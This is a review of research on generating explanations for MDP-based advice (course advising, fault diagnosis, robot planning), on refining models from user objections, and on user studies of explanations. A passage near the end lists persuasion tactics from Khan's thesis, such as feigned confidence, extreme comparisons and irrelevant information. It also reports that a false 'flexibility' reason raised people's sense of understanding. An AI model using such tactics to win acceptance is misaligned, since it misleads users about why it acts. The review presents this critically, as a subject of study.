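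Suppose a technician can replace a part, which is worth 25, or run two tests, which are worth 100 if both succeed and nothing otherwise. The tests succeed with probabilities $p$ and $q$. In the model, both are 0.6, so testing is worth 36 and is the recommended action. The technician would replace the part instead, which is optimal only if $100pq \le 25$. The pairs (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) both satisfy this, but their average, (0.6, 0.6), doesn't. A set that doesn't contain every weighted average of its members is called non-convex, and a search in such a set can get stuck far from the best solution.

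Khan handles this by changing only some of the probabilities at a time. With $p$ held at 0.6, the constraint becomes $60q \le 25$, which is linear in $q$. He applies this to models in which every step records one new test result or course grade, so no state recurs and the states form levels according to how many results are known. Each level's probabilities occur at most once in any run, so the search can solve a linear program for one level, move to the next, and repeat. The gap $\delta$ never shrinks from one linear program to the next, but the search may still end without a solution. It then restarts from other random values. This division into levels would not work for handwashing, where states recur.

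The objective can produce implausible probabilities. In the technician's case, setting $q$ to 0 gives the largest gap, so the program would return a model in which the second test never succeeds, although the technician said only that replacing the part was better. The objective doesn't keep the new probabilities near the designer's, and the published listing starts from random ones.

For factored models, the program adjusts one family of probabilities at a time, such as the probability of each result of a test given the results that affect it. When there are too many states to compute the action values exactly, the program estimates them from sampled runs.

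### How well the refinement worked

Khan and colleagues judged the refined models in three ways. They measured the difference between the new and true probabilities using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure for comparing distributions. They also counted the states in which the refined and true models had the same best action, and measured how much reward the new policy earned under the true probabilities.

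The first experiment used random models with four tests. As the number of expert choices grew, the refined model came closer to the true one, and the other two measures also improved. The experts were simulated from the true model, so they never made mistakes.

In the second experiment, on fault diagnosis with four tests and four causes, the program produced a worse model when it treated every state separately. The refined model satisfied the constraints but was farther from the truth than the model it was meant to correct. The factored version did better on the same problem because it kept the structure of the tests. So a model can agree with an expert's choices and still have the wrong probabilities.

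The largest experiment used records of real diagnostic sessions in manufacturing. Over seven weeks, 157 sessions had produced a network of 115 tests and 82 causes, but only 20 sessions yielded usable choices, 32 in total. Khan and colleagues removed the parts of the network that these choices didn't affect, which left seven smaller networks, the largest with more than 14 million states. The program often found no model that satisfied all the constraints, so after ten restarts they kept the model that violated them least.

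Nobody knew the true probabilities, so Khan and colleagues sampled 100 stand-ins for the true model from the models that satisfied all 32 of the expert's choices. Even a small subset of the choices brought the program's model closer to these stand-ins. This shows that some of an expert's choices help to predict the rest, but not that the program recovered the real chances of each fault. The choices came from logs of what the expert did. Nobody in these experiments read an explanation and rejected it, so the full cycle from explanation to objection to correction remains untested.

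An earlier proposal, *Refining Diagnostic POMDPs with User Feedback* (Khan, Poupart and Agosta, 2010), also included constraints on the rewards. The thesis leaves open how to refine rewards and transition probabilities together. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (2024) also infers probabilities from an expert's choices, but allows several good actions, whose values must lie within a small margin of each other. All other actions must be worse by at least that margin.

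### Expectations as limits on visits

Mechergui and Sreedharan assume the opposite, that the machine's model is correct and the user misunderstands it. The user writes a reward function that would produce the behaviour she wants if the world worked as she believes.

The human's expectations are limits on occupancy frequencies. Each expectation consists of a set of states, a relation such as "equal to" or "at most", and a number. A reward function is human-sufficient if every policy that she thinks the machine might choose would meet her expectations in her own model. It is misspecified if some optimal policy in the machine's model breaks at least one of them.

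Suppose the workshop owner, like the mechanic, believes that a maintained machine survives a night with probability 0.8, but this time the true probability is 0.5. She expects at most 0.5 discounted days with a broken machine. In her model, a reward of 3 per working day leads to maintenance and 0.33 discounted broken days, so the reward is human-sufficient. The true number is 0.67, so the reward is misspecified. No policy could meet her expectation, and a program can only report this to her.

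In other cases the machine could do what she wants, but no reward that she would accept can make it do so. Mechergui and Sreedharan's example is an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has confused them. Any reward that she believes will lead to the safe state makes the agent press the wrong switch. They conclude that it makes no sense to look for her one "true" reward function. (The example works because the agent can't act in the end states, so she can only reward it for pressing a switch. If she could reward it for arriving in the safe state, the same reward would work in both models.)

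Their method therefore looks for a policy that meets the expectations, without constructing a new reward. It covers two kinds of expectation: some states must never be visited, and others must be visited at least sometimes. The program knows the user's model and her reward function, but not which states these are. It works as follows:

1. In the user's model, find all states that no optimal policy visits. Any state she wants to avoid must be among them. Then find all states that every optimal policy visits, which must include her goals. The program tests each state with the linear program for ordinary MDPs, adding the condition that the total reward stays at its maximum.
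2. In the machine's model, look for frequencies $x$ that avoid all the possible forbidden states and reach all the possible goals. Each such state $i$ gets a variable $d_i \ge 0$ that measures how far the solution falls short, and the program minimises $\sum_i d_i$.
3. If some $d_i$ is above 0, ask the user about that state: "Do I need to avoid it?" or "Do I need to visit it?" Her answer either makes the condition compulsory or removes it. Then solve the program again.

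For a possible forbidden state, the condition in step 2 is $\sum_a x(s_i, a) = d_i$. For a possible goal, the paper gives $\sum_a x(s_i, a) + d_i \ge 0$. Every policy satisfies this, even one that keeps the robot at its starting point, because frequencies are never negative. The right-hand side should be a small positive number, and the compulsory version for confirmed goals needs the same correction. Without it, the paper's guarantee that the chosen policy never violates an expectation doesn't hold for goals.

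Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid, each with slight errors in the user's model. In one, the user doesn't know about a moving walkway. They compared the method with a simplified version of inverse reward design, a technique for inferring the intended reward from the written one. The table shows averages for the largest grid of each kind.

| Grid | Questions to the user | Time (seconds) | Expectations violated by inverse reward design |
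| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walkway, 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles, 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms, 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle, 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze, 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.42 |

A third method, which also asks questions, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. The number of questions was small compared with the number of states, which is encouraging. But inverse reward design had less information because it couldn't ask questions. The "user" was also a program that always answered correctly, and the method had an exact copy of the user's mistaken model, which would be hard to get from a real person.

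In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) relax that last assumption by allowing a set of possible user models. They look for wishes that a user doesn't mention because she expects them to be fulfilled anyway. For example, a tourist who asks the way to a museum may look forward to crossing the river but not mention it because she doesn't know there is a metro. In her model, the river is a bottleneck, a state that every route to the goal passes through.

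Their program collects the bottlenecks from all the possible user models and plans its questions to minimize the expected number it asks. They prove that it should first ask about any bottlenecks the machine can't reach. On 8 × 8 grids it needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for asking about every bottleneck, although it saved no questions in the four-rooms grid. These tests again used simulated users, with three runs per setting. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gives language models a similar task, asking them to name a person's missing goals from the person's model, the robot's model and the plan the person expects.

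### When the user is wrong

When a supervisor rejects an explanation, Khan's method assumes that the model is wrong, while expectation alignment assumes that the supervisor is wrong. Suppose a machine correctly recommends switch A because it leads to the safe state. The supervisor, who has confused the switches, rejects the explanation and says that B is right. Khan's method would change the model so that B leads to the safe state, which copies her mistake into the machine. Expectation alignment would keep the model, confirm that she wants the safe state, and press A. But if the model had the switches the wrong way round and the supervisor was right, Khan's method would fix the model and expectation alignment would send the agent to the unsafe state.

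Either method can detect some contradictions. If a technician prefers a final action worth 0 to one worth 5, and the model fixes both rewards, no transition probabilities can justify her preference, so the gap $\delta$ stays negative. This could mean that she made a mistake or that the rewards are wrong. In a less clear-cut case, it could also mean that the search got stuck. In expectation alignment, a user may insist on visits that the machine's model doesn't allow, and the linear program then has no solution.

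A consistent mistake can't be detected this way. If the workshop owner neglected her machine for a week, got lucky, and now insists that neglect is better, Khan's method can easily change the model to fit her view. The next explanation will come from the changed model, so she'll read that neglect leads to a working machine at least as often as maintenance does. Her approval of that explanation wouldn't be evidence that the model is right.

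A record of how often the machine actually survived would settle the question. Khan and colleagues suggest that future work combine expert choices with observed transitions. The thesis similarly combines choices with data for Bayesian networks, which model single decisions instead of sequences. In tests on diagnostic networks, this generally gave better models than using either alone.

Later work acknowledges more openly that users may be wrong. *BASIS* (2026) notes that research on helpful agents often treats the user as a reliable source, although her beliefs about her surroundings may be false or outdated. It tests whether agents notice requests based on such beliefs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) warns that its measure of how well a reward matches a person's preferences may mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. *Modeling Human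 Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents what a person thinks an agent did as expected discounted counts of transitions, inferred from what she could observe. If such a belief model were accurate, a designer could use it to tell whether a person is objecting to something the agent never did.

*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) has the robot ask questions to correct its beliefs about what the user values, and give explanations to correct the user's beliefs about the situation and the robot's actions. If the user steps into the road without seeing a car, the robot should act on what it sees rather than what she believes. For a single user, this approach treats her values as correct by definition, so she can be wrong only about the facts. The robot still needs some reason to trust its own view of the road over hers.

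## Studies of how people use the explanations

Khan and colleagues (2009) showed course-advising explanations to 37 computer science students at the University of Waterloo. Each student read five recommendations for different situations. The program had generated the explanations for three, and advisers had written the other two, so the students gave 111 responses to generated explanations.

| Student's response to a generated explanation | Share of responses |
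| --- | --- |
| Could understand it without other information | 59% |
| Believed it was accurate | 76% |
| Gained extra information that helped with the decision | 71% |
| Would need information beyond the explanation | 69% |

At least 31 of the 111 responses called the explanation understandable but still asked for more, because the counts for those two rows (65 and 77) add up to 142. Most of the requests were about the model rather than the explanation. Students wanted the model to account for their interests, their career plans and the difficulty of each course.

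Students who couldn't understand an explanation on its own mostly wanted to know how the program had obtained its probabilities, or how often other pairs of courses would lead to the same result. A student needs the frequencies for other pairs to check a minimal sufficient explanation (MSE) herself. A few students asked how much data the figures were based on before they would judge the accuracy. They were right to ask, since a student can't tell from an explanation whether the pass rates are wrong, and the 76% measures trust rather than accuracy.

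Khan and colleagues also asked each student to compare the generated explanations with the advisers'.

| Students' choice | Both together | Adviser's only | Generated only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most convincing | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| Most trustworthy | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| Easiest to understand | 32% | 65% | at most 3% |

Few students wanted the generated explanations alone. The preference for both is encouraging, but choosing "both" on a questionnaire takes less time than reading two explanations. Khan and colleagues think the advisers' versions were easier to understand because they were more personal and used the vocabulary of the degree. Because the explanations differed in both wording and content, the comparison can't show whether students would still prefer the advisers' reasons if the program's were worded as naturally.

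If such a program were online, 86% of the students said they would use it at home while choosing courses, 89% before meeting an adviser, and 70% after the meeting. Many of the others expected the adviser's advice to already include the program's information.

### Nine changes of mind

The study's closest measure of decisions was a count of how often students disagreed with the recommendation. They initially disagreed in 26 of the 111 cases, and in 9 of these (35%) the explanation convinced them to accept it. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 19% to 54%. In most of the other 17 cases, the student's decision depended on something outside the model, so no explanation of the model could have resolved the disagreement.

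Those students may have been right to refuse, because the best pair of courses for completing a degree can still be a poor choice for someone who dislikes both subjects. We don't know whether the nine who changed their minds set aside similar objections, or whether they later took the courses and did well.

The study also had no control group that received misleading explanations. Some students could have been recommended pair B from the earlier example, worth 130, with the true statement that it leads to three areas more often than pair A, worth 140. If a third of the doubters had accepted B too, the explanations would be equally persuasive for good and bad advice. If far fewer had accepted it, we could conclude that the explanations help students tell good advice from bad. Another group should have seen the recommendation twice with no explanation, because some people will accept a recommendation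 just because they are asked again.

In 85 cases the student agreed with the advice from the start, and Khan and colleagues don't report whether the explanation made the student reconsider in any of them. A useful explanation should sometimes do that, for instance when a student learns from it that the advice is meant to meet a requirement she doesn't care about.

### What the advisers thought

The Waterloo advisers expected the explanations to help students with poor results by drawing their attention to requirements they were likely to miss. They also expected students who care a lot about grades to like the explanations. The advisers thought they could use the transition probabilities themselves to check their impressions of which courses were easy or hard.

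The advisers doubted that an online program could replace them, because they also consider a student's interests and career, the difficulty of a course, and stereotypes about subjects and professors. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a later study of college advising assisted by an algorithm, gives some support to their view that advisers add something. It estimates that about two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly used context that the algorithm lacked.

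### Advice without probabilities

Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith of the University of Kentucky described a rival program in *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes* (2011). They regard explicit probabilities as the most troublesome part of existing explanations, because people reason badly with them. They call their program's output an argument, which is meant to convince someone who doubts a claim, rather than an explanation, which tells people who already accept the claim why it is true. The program therefore selects the true statements that are likely to influence students most. They call this a "most convincing" approach and contrast it with "most coverage", their name for methods like the MSE that account for a minimum share of the reward.

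Their model recommends one course at a time towards a minor in computer science, with a reward of 4 for a good grade and 2 for a pass. To explain a recommendation, the program looks two steps ahead. Let $V_2(s, a_1, a_2)$ be the value of taking action $a_1$, then $a_2$, and following the policy after that. For each possible next action $a$ and each alternative $a_i$ to the recommended action $\pi(s)$, the program computes

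$$\Delta(a_i, a) = V_2(s, \pi(s), a) - V_2(s, a_i, a)$$

A negative result means the alternative would be better preparation for $a$. The program counts the alternatives with negative results and mentions the next actions with the lowest counts. In one example, it recommends a course on program design. No alternative is better preparation for software engineering or discrete mathematics, so the student reads that the course "will best prepare" her for those two. One alternative is better preparation for algorithms, so she reads only that the course "will prepare" her for it.

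The student may recognise this kind of reason from advisers. It also suits courses like Calculus II, which earns no reward in the model but improves a student's chances in later mathematics courses.

The method doesn't check whether the policy would ever take the next action that an explanation mentions. In the workshop, maintaining the machine today instead of neglecting it doubles the later rewards from either action tomorrow, from 0.5 to 1 for maintenance and from 0.44 to 0.88 for neglect. Both next actions have a count of zero, so the owner could read that maintaining the machine today best prepares her for neglecting it tomorrow. This is true, because any plan is worth more with a working machine. The counts also ignore the size of the differences, and a worse course can still be the best preparation for something. These statements therefore can't prove that the recommendation is optimal.

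A second part of the program bases its explanations on the results of past students, using 2,693 grades from 955 people. Suppose that 46% of everyone who took program design got a good grade, compared with 65% of those who had done well in introductory programming. A student who did well in introductory programming then reads that people with her grade are more likely to do well in program design. The program includes only comparisons that show a higher chance of a good result. If she had also done badly in calculus, and only 30% of students with that record got a good grade, the program would leave that comparison out.

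When the program expresses a chance, it uses "very likely" above 0.8, "likely" above 0.5, and "unlikely" or "very unlikely" below that. A 51% chance and a 79% chance of completing a degree are both "likely". Dodson and colleagues accept that people attach different numbers to such words, but point to evidence that people agree fairly well on the order of the words. Khan raises the same problem in his thesis. His own templates use "likely" for every outcome, even one with a frequency of 0.33, although they also print the number.

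### What the Kentucky surveys found

In 2011, Dodson and colleagues planned to ask students and advisers to compare the two approaches. The journal version of their work is *An english-language argumentation interface for explanation generation with Markov decision processes* (Dodson, Mattei and colleagues, 2013). Khan reports that Dodson and colleagues compared their explanations with his in a user study and found that users were more accepting of theirs, but he gives no figures. They had designed the program to gain users' acceptance, but greater acceptance would not show that students chose better courses or could tell when the program was wrong.

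In *Lessons Learned from Development of a Software Tool to Support Academic Advising*, Mattei, Dodson and colleagues published figures on how people viewed the Kentucky advice itself. In a paper survey, 65 students in introductory computer science courses and 130 in introductory psychology courses evaluated the program's advice for two fictional students, one with a grade average of about 3.5 and one with 2.3. Ten advisers also took part.

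About three quarters of the computer science group and 80% of the psychology group said they consider how past students did, how a course prepares them for later ones, or both. The program gives these two kinds of reasons. Fewer than 8% of the computer science group, and nobody in the psychology group, asked for more numbers and statistics.

At Waterloo, by contrast, students often asked for more frequencies. This difference may arise because Khan and colleagues studied only computer science students. It may also depend on what people had just read, since seeing "0.86 times" naturally makes a reader wonder about the figure for other courses, and "will best prepare you" gives no number to compare.

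In the Kentucky survey, 55% of the computer science group and 73% of the psychology group said they would often or always use the recommendations if the university's existing software included them. Mattei and colleagues found that the computer science students were more wary and had many questions about how the model was built. The Waterloo figures may therefore understate how readily other students would trust generated explanations.

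The advisers gave the advice a median of 4 out of 5 for correctness and 3 out of 5 for clarity. They were less satisfied with the advice for the struggling student, because the program couldn't discuss a change of major with her. Seven of the ten said they would rarely or never use the program or recommend it. Seven also rated comparisons with past students as the least important part of advising, although many students liked them. Advisers and students would have chosen different sentences, so the designer of an explanation meant to convince has to decide which group it is for.

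### Shorter explanations and irrelevant reasons

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate explanations of a robot's route. Each participant saw three grid maps with seven explanations per map, and rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it.

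A plain explanation named only the move, such as east at square 10. Others added that the move led to the shortest route or to the most flexible one. Chen and colleagues measure flexibility by how many important choices the robot would still have later. A "selective" explanation described only the squares where the choice of move mattered, and a combined version used all three ideas.

Adding either reason, the shortest route or flexibility, raised people's ratings of their own understanding. When choosing between explanations, 46% preferred the version about the shortest route and 38% preferred the plain one. In the flexibility comparison, 48% preferred the version about flexibility and 32% preferred the plain one.

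But all the routes in the study had been planned only to minimise distance, so "because it leads to the most flexible future route" was not the planner's real reason. People still felt that they understood the robot better after reading it. Their trust matched the planner's real reason a little better. It was hardly higher with the flexibility reason than with the plain explanation, but much higher with the distance reason.

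People rated their understanding lower when the explanation covered only the important squares, but they spent less time on it. The full list of moves was the choice of 57.7%, compared with 26.3% who preferred the selective version. MSEs omit reasons rather than moves, so the result may not apply to them, but it shows that people may dislike an explanation for leaving out things that make no difference to the choice.

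Chen and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations increase understanding and trust, but their detailed results are more mixed, since the combined explanation did not improve understanding as they had expected. They also treat all 2,100 ratings as independent in their statistical tests, although each person gave 21 of them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

### Describing and predicting an agent

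Anderson and colleagues compared people's ratings of their understanding with what they actually knew about an agent. They studied 124 students at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The students watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly chose which of four areas of a map to attack. One group saw bars showing each action's value separately for six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. A second group saw saliency maps, which highlight the objects that most affect the agent's values. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither.

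At each of 14 decisions, the student predicted which attack the agent would choose, then saw the agent's choice and its explanation. Afterwards, every student described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

Students who saw both saliency maps and bars gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). Overall, students who saw the bars also did significantly better than those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the effect of saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The bars may have helped partly by leading people to use the right words. Descriptions earned points for saying that the agent maximised its score, and a tutorial had already introduced the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score.

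Better evidence comes from a flaw that the tutorial didn't mention. The agent predicted heavy losses from damage to friendly forts even when it was attacking enemies, although its learned policy appeared never to attack a friendly fort if it had another option. Anderson and colleagues traced this to training, when the agent sometimes acted at random and learned values that included the resulting losses. Eight students noticed the problem, and all of them had seen the bars. They were only about one in eight of the people who saw the bars, but they were non-experts who found an error in an agent's predictions, and helping people do that is one of the main purposes of explanations.

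The accuracy of the students' predictions varied greatly from one decision to the next, and there was no evidence that any group improved over the session. The students predicted each attack before seeing its explanation, so to succeed they had to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations. A student might learn that the agent avoids damage to friendly forts and still be unable to judge how much that would affect its decision on a new map.

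### Telling good plans from bad ones

In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) tested whether users can tell if advice suits them, which they need to know when deciding whether to follow it. Their example is a robot that delivers a package in a building and tries to save time, avoid collisions and stay out of private areas. It chooses the plan with the lowest weighted sum of these three costs, but its weights may differ from the user's.

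The explanation starts with the plan's expected results in ordinary units, such as 10 minutes of travel and 0.8 collisions. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so a total penalty would mean little to the user. The robot therefore reports how many locations it expects to pass through non-intrusively and how many somewhat intrusively. These are expected visit counts, like those in Khan and colleagues' explanations, but without discounting.

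To explain what it gave up, the robot looks for one alternative plan per objective. It solves the linear program for visit frequencies again with an added limit, for example that the expected travel time must be at least 5 minutes shorter. Extra yes-or-no variables ensure that the new plan has only one action in each state, because a plan that mixes actions at random would be harder to describe. The user reads that the robot could save 5 minutes by taking another route, but with 0.4 more collisions on average, and that it didn't consider the saving worth the risk. If no plan can improve an objective, the robot reports that the objective's value is already the best possible.

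In the course example, an explanation in the same format would show a student that pair B would raise her frequency for three areas from 0.5 to 0.7 but lower her frequency for six courses from 0.9 to 0.6. She could then decide whether she agreed with the program's choice of A.

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the data from the 99 who passed checks that they understood the task. Each person received a set of preferences expressed as prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged whether each of three plans was the best available at those prices. Half of the plans were the best, and the rest were best for a different set of prices. The control group saw each plan on a map with its expected results. The other group also saw one to three alternatives with an explanation of the trade-offs.

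The alternatives multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Sukkerd and colleagues describe this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds are not probabilities. The coefficients of their regression give these probabilities of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

| | Plan suits the user | Plan doesn't suit the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
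| Without alternatives | 68% | 44% |
| With alternatives | 89% | 75% |

Without the alternatives, people accepted more than half of the unsuitable plans. With them, they accepted about a quarter.

The Waterloo study had no equivalent of the right-hand column. With the explanations, the rate of correct rejection rose from 44% to 75%. If an explanation had raised the rate of correct acceptance from 68% to 89% only by making people more inclined to say yes, it would have lowered the rate of correct rejection to about 17%. Sukkerd and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the explanations helped with the two kinds of plan.

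The task was easier than most real decisions in one respect. Participants had exact prices for everything, so they could calculate whether any alternative was cheaper overall than the robot's plan. A student choosing courses, by contrast, has no price for an unmet requirement. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a short list of good alternatives when they know what they want. It doesn't show that they understood how the robot had planned its route, although Sukkerd and colleagues also use correct answers to measure this.

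The explanations also raised participants' confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. But participants were just as confident about unsuitable plans as about suitable ones, even though they judged the unsuitable ones less accurately.

### Persuasion and accuracy

These studies differ in what would happen to their results if an explanation gave a convincing but wrong reason.

| Study | Participants | Measure | Likely effect of a convincing but wrong reason |
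| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues | 37 students | Opinions and changes of mind | Better result |
| Mattei and colleagues | 195 students, 10 advisers | Opinions of the advice | Better result |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 online workers | Ratings, preferences and time | Better ratings, as flexibility showed |
| Anderson and colleagues | 124 students | Descriptions and predictions of an agent | Worse predictions |
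| Sukkerd and colleagues | 99 online workers | Correct acceptance and rejection | More unsuitable plans accepted |

(The study by Nashed and colleagues, in which people ranked explanations of a car's behaviour, also measured opinions.)

A designer can improve users' opinions of an explanation without improving the explanation itself. Khan's thesis lists ways to exploit cognitive biases if the main purpose is to gain users' acceptance. The program could express confidence, compare its choice with extreme alternatives to make the choice look good, or add irrelevant information to sway the user. It could also choose the sentences that people are most likely to accept, whether or not they justify the action. Khan presents these as possibilities and says that his own explanations are for rational decision-makers who want to know whether the model is correct.

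He also suggests rescaling the rewards so that bad outcomes have small positive values instead of negative ones, but his proof shows that this would not change an MSE.

The persuasive Kentucky wording may help a student when a frequency would not, if her only objection to a good course is that she dislikes reading probabilities. Dodson and colleagues also require every statement to be factual. But a selection of true statements can still mislead, for example if a student reads about her good programming grade and not her bad calculus grade. An MSE also leaves out information, but it must pass a test that only an explanation of the best action can pass. The Kentucky program has no such test, so it could produce equally convincing paragraphs for a worse course.

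Printing enough information to expose a bad recommendation helps only if people read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an online study of decision support systems in which participants often spent little time on the explanations and didn't always consider them in detail. This surprised the researchers, who had set out to study trust, and they went on to analyse what makes people consider an explanation carefully and how that affects their openness to changing their minds. If course advising is similar, some of the nine students who changed their minds at Waterloo may have been responding more to being given a reason than to its content. Khan and colleagues didn't record reading times, so their data can't show whether this happened.
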